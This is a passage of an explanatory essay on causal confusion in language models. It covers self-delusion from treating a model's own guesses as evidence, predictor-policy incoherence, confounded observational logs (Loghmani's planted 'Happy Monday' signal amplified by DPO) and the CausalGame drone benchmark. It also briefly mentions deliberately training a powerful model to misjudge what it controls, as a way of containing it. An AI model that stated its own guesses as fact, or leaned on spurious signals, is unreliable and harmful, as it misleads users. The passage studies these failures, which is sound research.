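$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2).$$

A model that has only learned to predict human text keeps the factor, like the conditional imitator at the five-armed bandit.

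Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. To see how this could happen, using invented numbers, suppose half of all restaurants serve cheeseburgers and the rest serve tacos, and people who describe a menu in the training text get it right 95% of the time. The model hasn't seen the menu and says "cheeseburgers" at random. The customer answers "Really?", which in the training text is three times as likely to follow a false statement as a true one. The model's own word multiplies the odds of cheeseburgers by 19 and the customer's doubt divides them by three, so the model gives cheeseburgers a probability of 86%. If it didn't count its own word as evidence, the probability would be 25%. The two calculations would agree if the customer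 pasted in the menu.

To avoid the error, a model would have to learn two versions of every word, one for when somebody else wrote it and one for when the model did. For three words with two possible values each, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. Chat systems mark who wrote each part of a conversation, but this isn't enough by itself, because if well-informed people wrote the sample replies, the model learns that whoever writes the replies is well informed.

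Douglas and colleagues, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author have usually checked. This may explain some of the confident falsehoods known as hallucinations. Their experiments used small networks playing games, however, and they leave full-scale language models to later work.

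If unstated reasons cause the trouble, writing them down should help. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight frontier reasoning models on video games that they had to learn by playing. Models that could see only their past observations and actions solved 13% to 31% of the levels. When their earlier reasoning stayed in view, several solved more than 80% of the levels in two of the games. The theory predicts this improvement, since labelling a guess as a guess stops it from looking like knowledge. But written reasoning also helps a model to plan, so the result is only weak evidence about delusions.

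### Playing as if somebody worse will finish the game

To predict an agent's next action, a model must also predict, at least implicitly, how well that agent will play later. Douglas and colleagues show the consequences with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from games in which players choose at random, then plays by choosing the card it predicts a winner would choose.

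A quarter of the random players who start with a diamond go on to win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and the model, which copies winners, does so two thirds of the time. Yet it would win every time if it started with a diamond, because all the winners who started that way played two more diamonds, and the model would do the same. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the other two.

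Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The runner made this mistake by taking the forest path although the ridge was safe for anyone who turned correctly. The hidden variable is the player's skill. A language model could make a similar mistake. If most people who open with a certain bold step go on to get the proof wrong, a model that aims for a correct proof will tend to avoid that step, even if it could have finished the proof.

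A bigger model or more games between random players wouldn't help, because the prediction is already correct for those players. What does help is to let the model play, train it on its own games, and again have it do what a winner would do. In the card game, each round of this doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
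| Model copying their winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one round on its own games | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After four rounds | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general for games with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a single win or loss at the end. Write $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ for the policy that results from conditioning $\pi$ on winning. They measure incoherence by

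$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the first policy gives every action some chance in every state, repeating $\mathcal{G}$ leads to an optimal policy and $\kappa$ falls to zero.

The proof starts from the last move. After $k$ rounds, the probability of an action at that move is proportional to $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(\text{win} \mid s, a)^k$. If one action wins 90% of the time and another 60%, the odds in favour of the better one grow by half in every round, or about 58-fold in ten. Once the last moves are nearly optimal, the model's win rate after each choice of the preceding move is close to the rate under optimal play, and the same argument applies to that move and so on back to the first. The theorem assumes that the recorded state contains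 everything relevant, so it doesn't cover hidden observations.

Their test used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They trained a network of 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games and had it aim to win against a random opponent. They then trained it for two more rounds, each on 10,000 of its own games. A win counted 1 and a draw ½. When the network moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. Although it moved first in all the new games, its average score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round, and stayed there after the second. The measured gap between the network's ordinary play and its play when aiming to win did not shrink steadily, but the theorem guarantees that only in the limit. The network still made many mistakes after two rounds, since a player who makes none never loses at this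 game.

### Practice against a real padlock

Training a model on its own behaviour can also stop it from treating its actions as evidence, provided that the results come from outside the model. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five have a new secret setting each time. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock always opens once they have set the last switches. A model trained on these games flips some switches and then predicts that the lock will open, as it did for the experts.

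The researchers let the model play, labelled the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it on them. Their delusion measure, which compares the model's predictions of success with the true probabilities, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. A model that was certain of something with a one-in-four chance would score 1.3863. The share of locks opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player would do about as well by trying five of the 32 possible settings, so the model's predictions had become more realistic but its searching had hardly improved. A network trained through practice without expert games opened only 0.05% of the locks, so the expert data still helped.

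The cure works because the model chose its switches without knowing the code, just as the lander's learner pressed keys without knowing the wiring, but somebody still has to check the lock. Ortega and colleagues describe what happens if nobody does. A model writes a great deal of text, the text ends up in a web collection, and a later round of training reinforces the model's delusions. If a model guessed the name, a page that names Maxwell as the author adds no evidence about who the author was.

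Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility of leaving the flaws in place. A developer might deliberately train a powerful model to be mistaken about what it can control, to keep it from carrying out dangerous plans. They don't test this idea.

### Headlines and answers with a recorded score

Companies often have years of logs showing which text they published and how readers responded. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, studies what a model learns from such logs. In one example, listings on the rental site Airbnb do better when their titles contain "affordable", but cheap properties attract more bookings anyway. A model that learns from the titles alone might call a luxury riverside house affordable.

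Loghmani demonstrated the problem with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small language model in two stages. After learning to imitate the answers, the model used "Happy" in 13.7% of its replies, close to the one in seven expected from the data. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the higher-scoring of two answers. This raised the share to 21.2%. The increase came from a slight imbalance in the pairs with exactly one Monday answer, where the Monday answer had the higher score 958 times and the lower score 887 times, or 52% to 48%.

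Because the greeting was planted, the experiment shows that training can amplify a weak false signal, but not how often real logs contain one. Data from the news site Upworthy give a better idea of how useful logs are. The site had run thousands of A/B tests, showing randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. Loghmani trained one set of models on the comparisons and another on logs with a single headline from each test, then tested both on picking the better headline in new tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest model scored 0.82 with the comparisons and 0.74 with the logs. Confounding doesn't account for the whole gap, because the logs contained only about a quarter as many headlines.

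The models trained on logs had partly learned which months attracted more clicks. Stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's adjustments small, suppressed this and improved the choice of headlines. But the best penalty for choosing headlines was 50,000, far above the 18,000 that best predicted held-out logs, so an engineer with only logs would have set it too low.

### Subtracting a known cause

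Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the result $y$ is a sum:

$$y = g(T, F) + h(C) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $T$ is the text, $F$ is the other features, $C$ is the recorded confounders, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method estimates $h$ (using an instrumental variable in these experiments), subtracts the estimate from each result, and trains the model on what remains.

The true effects in real logs are unknown, so Loghmani tested the method on sports headlines with invented scores. A headline's score was its sentiment $s$ (how positive it sounded) plus a tenth of the popularity $p$ of its subject, plus noise. In one version, popularity depended only on where the team came from, with East Coast teams the most popular. In the other, gloomy headlines also went with popular subjects, through an extra term of $-10.5\,s$. Substituting this into the score gives

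$$y = s + 0.1\,(\text{region} - 10.5\,s) + \text{noise} = -0.05\,s + 0.1\,\text{region} + \text{noise}.$$

A positive tone raises the score, but in the records it appears to lower the score slightly. The table shows the average sentiment of the headlines each model wrote.

| What the model learned from | Popularity unrelated to tone | Gloom goes with popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
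| Raw scores | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw scores, with popularity as an input (better of two versions) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The model trained on raw scores also started naming East Coast teams about twice as often, which did not improve its headlines. A workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* adds a comparison with ODIN, a method that separates a known nuisance factor, such as length, from the reward. When the confounder was entangled with tone, DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN and the other baselines.

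The method corrects only for confounders that somebody has identified and recorded, and only if their effects add to the result. It also relies on knowing what causes what. As written, the second simulation computes popularity from the headline's own sentiment. If gloomy headlines did draw the extra readers, the model trained on raw scores would be right to use them. Loghmani intends a different explanation, that sad events both attract readers and lead to gloomy headlines, but the scores are the same in either case.

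Ratings of chatbot answers have similar weaknesses. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues show that DPO inherits bias from topic, style and users' objectives. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) also point to confounding by differences between users, and argue for targeted interventions when collecting data.

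Randomised data protect against confounders that nobody thought of. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes a method that combines a model of outcomes with data from a randomised experiment. The method continued to work when the outcome model was trained on confounded data, and even when it was trained on data with every outcome reversed, while a method that relied on the outcome model alone got much worse.

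### Whether scale is enough

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have argued that passive training will leave language models causally confused, however large they become. (They use the term more broadly than de Haan and colleagues, to include cases where the real cause isn't in the data.) In their example, people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't, but the records omit the weather. If it was sunny on 80% of the recorded occasions, the best prediction for someone in shorts is 77%. In a place where it is sunny only 20% of the time, the right figure is 38%. Adding records from more places changes the average, but no single prediction is right everywhere. A model also couldn't increase ice cream sales by handing out shorts.

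The second half of the argument is that people use these models to act, which creates situations the training data never contained. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* uses Pearl's notation to restate the point that interacting with the world requires $P(X \mid do(A))$, while a model trained on a static dataset learns $P(X \mid Y)$.

One reply is that compression favours real causes. A false pattern such as "shorts cause ice cream" covers few cases, and a model that must also account for sunburn, beaches and electricity bills will compress the data better by representing the sun. This is plausible when a hidden cause leaves many traces, as the weather does in text, but it fails when the cause leaves none. The lever and coin worlds produce identical records, and the shortest description of those records is that the outcome equals the action. A compressor would settle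 on that description even if the coin alone determined the outcome.

The recent evidence for this reply is mixed. Scale helped the game-playing networks of Yue and colleagues, but the right signal was visible on the screen. In Loghmani's main tests, larger models did better with both logs and experimental data, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. Larger models also needed stronger regularisation to avoid learning the monthly patterns. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' knowledge of population statistics with large surveys and found consistent and substantial errors. The models it tested had therefore not fully learned even the observational distribution, which is not enough on its own to determine the effects of actions.

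Video models show a related weakness. *What-If World* (2026) gave nine of them the same opening frame with two contrasting prompts and checked whether the two clips differed in the right way. The best model scored 51.7%. Every model did better when judged on single clips, so a model can produce a plausible scene without getting the effect of an action right.

Another reply is that text contains causal explanations. People write up experiments, and most of what any one person knows about tides or germs comes from reading. This is a good answer to the claim that a learner can never learn causes from passive data, because the causal hierarchy requires information about interventions, and a written report of a randomised trial supplies it even to a reader who never acts. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses what a language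 model has learned from text about likely confounders to help fill in variables missing from a dataset.

Knowing about confounders in general doesn't ensure that a model will suspect one in a new problem. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to design drones but showed them records only of drones that survived. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most survivors have broken antennas, and a model may wrongly conclude that it should strengthen the antenna. In the other family, a hidden mission zone determines both the altitude and the electromagnetic interference that brings drones down, so altitude looks like the cause of the losses. The models could test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a design.

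The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones home, compared with 49.0% for the initial design unchanged and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. AI judges found causal reasoning in the reports from only 5% to 7% of sessions. More reasoning computation made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 66.8%, 67.8% and 65.4% as its reasoning budget increased. Hidden confounders don't account for the whole shortfall, because the models also saw only the drones that survived. In a comparison without that restriction, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

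The remaining reply is that passive training is only the first stage. Developers then train models by letting them act and scoring the results, the remedy that worked on the padlock. This can correct a model wherever it practises and is trained on the actual results of its actions. Fine-tuning on old logs doesn't provide that practice, and it made the model worse in the Happy Monday experiment.

CausalGame tests whether models can use a chance to act in an unfamiliar problem. One GPT-5.5 version's survival rate was 9.4 points higher when it ran its own trials than when it received all the data at once, while Claude Opus 4.7's was 3.2 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was 10.3 points lower. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the value of acting. The designs that models tried and submitted are more informative. In 74% of the antenna sessions,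 the model tried no more than two settings for at least one component. In about 10%, it found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In one Claude Opus 4.5 session, 70% of the drones survived with the antenna at 5, the top of the best range, but the model submitted a design with the antenna at 10.
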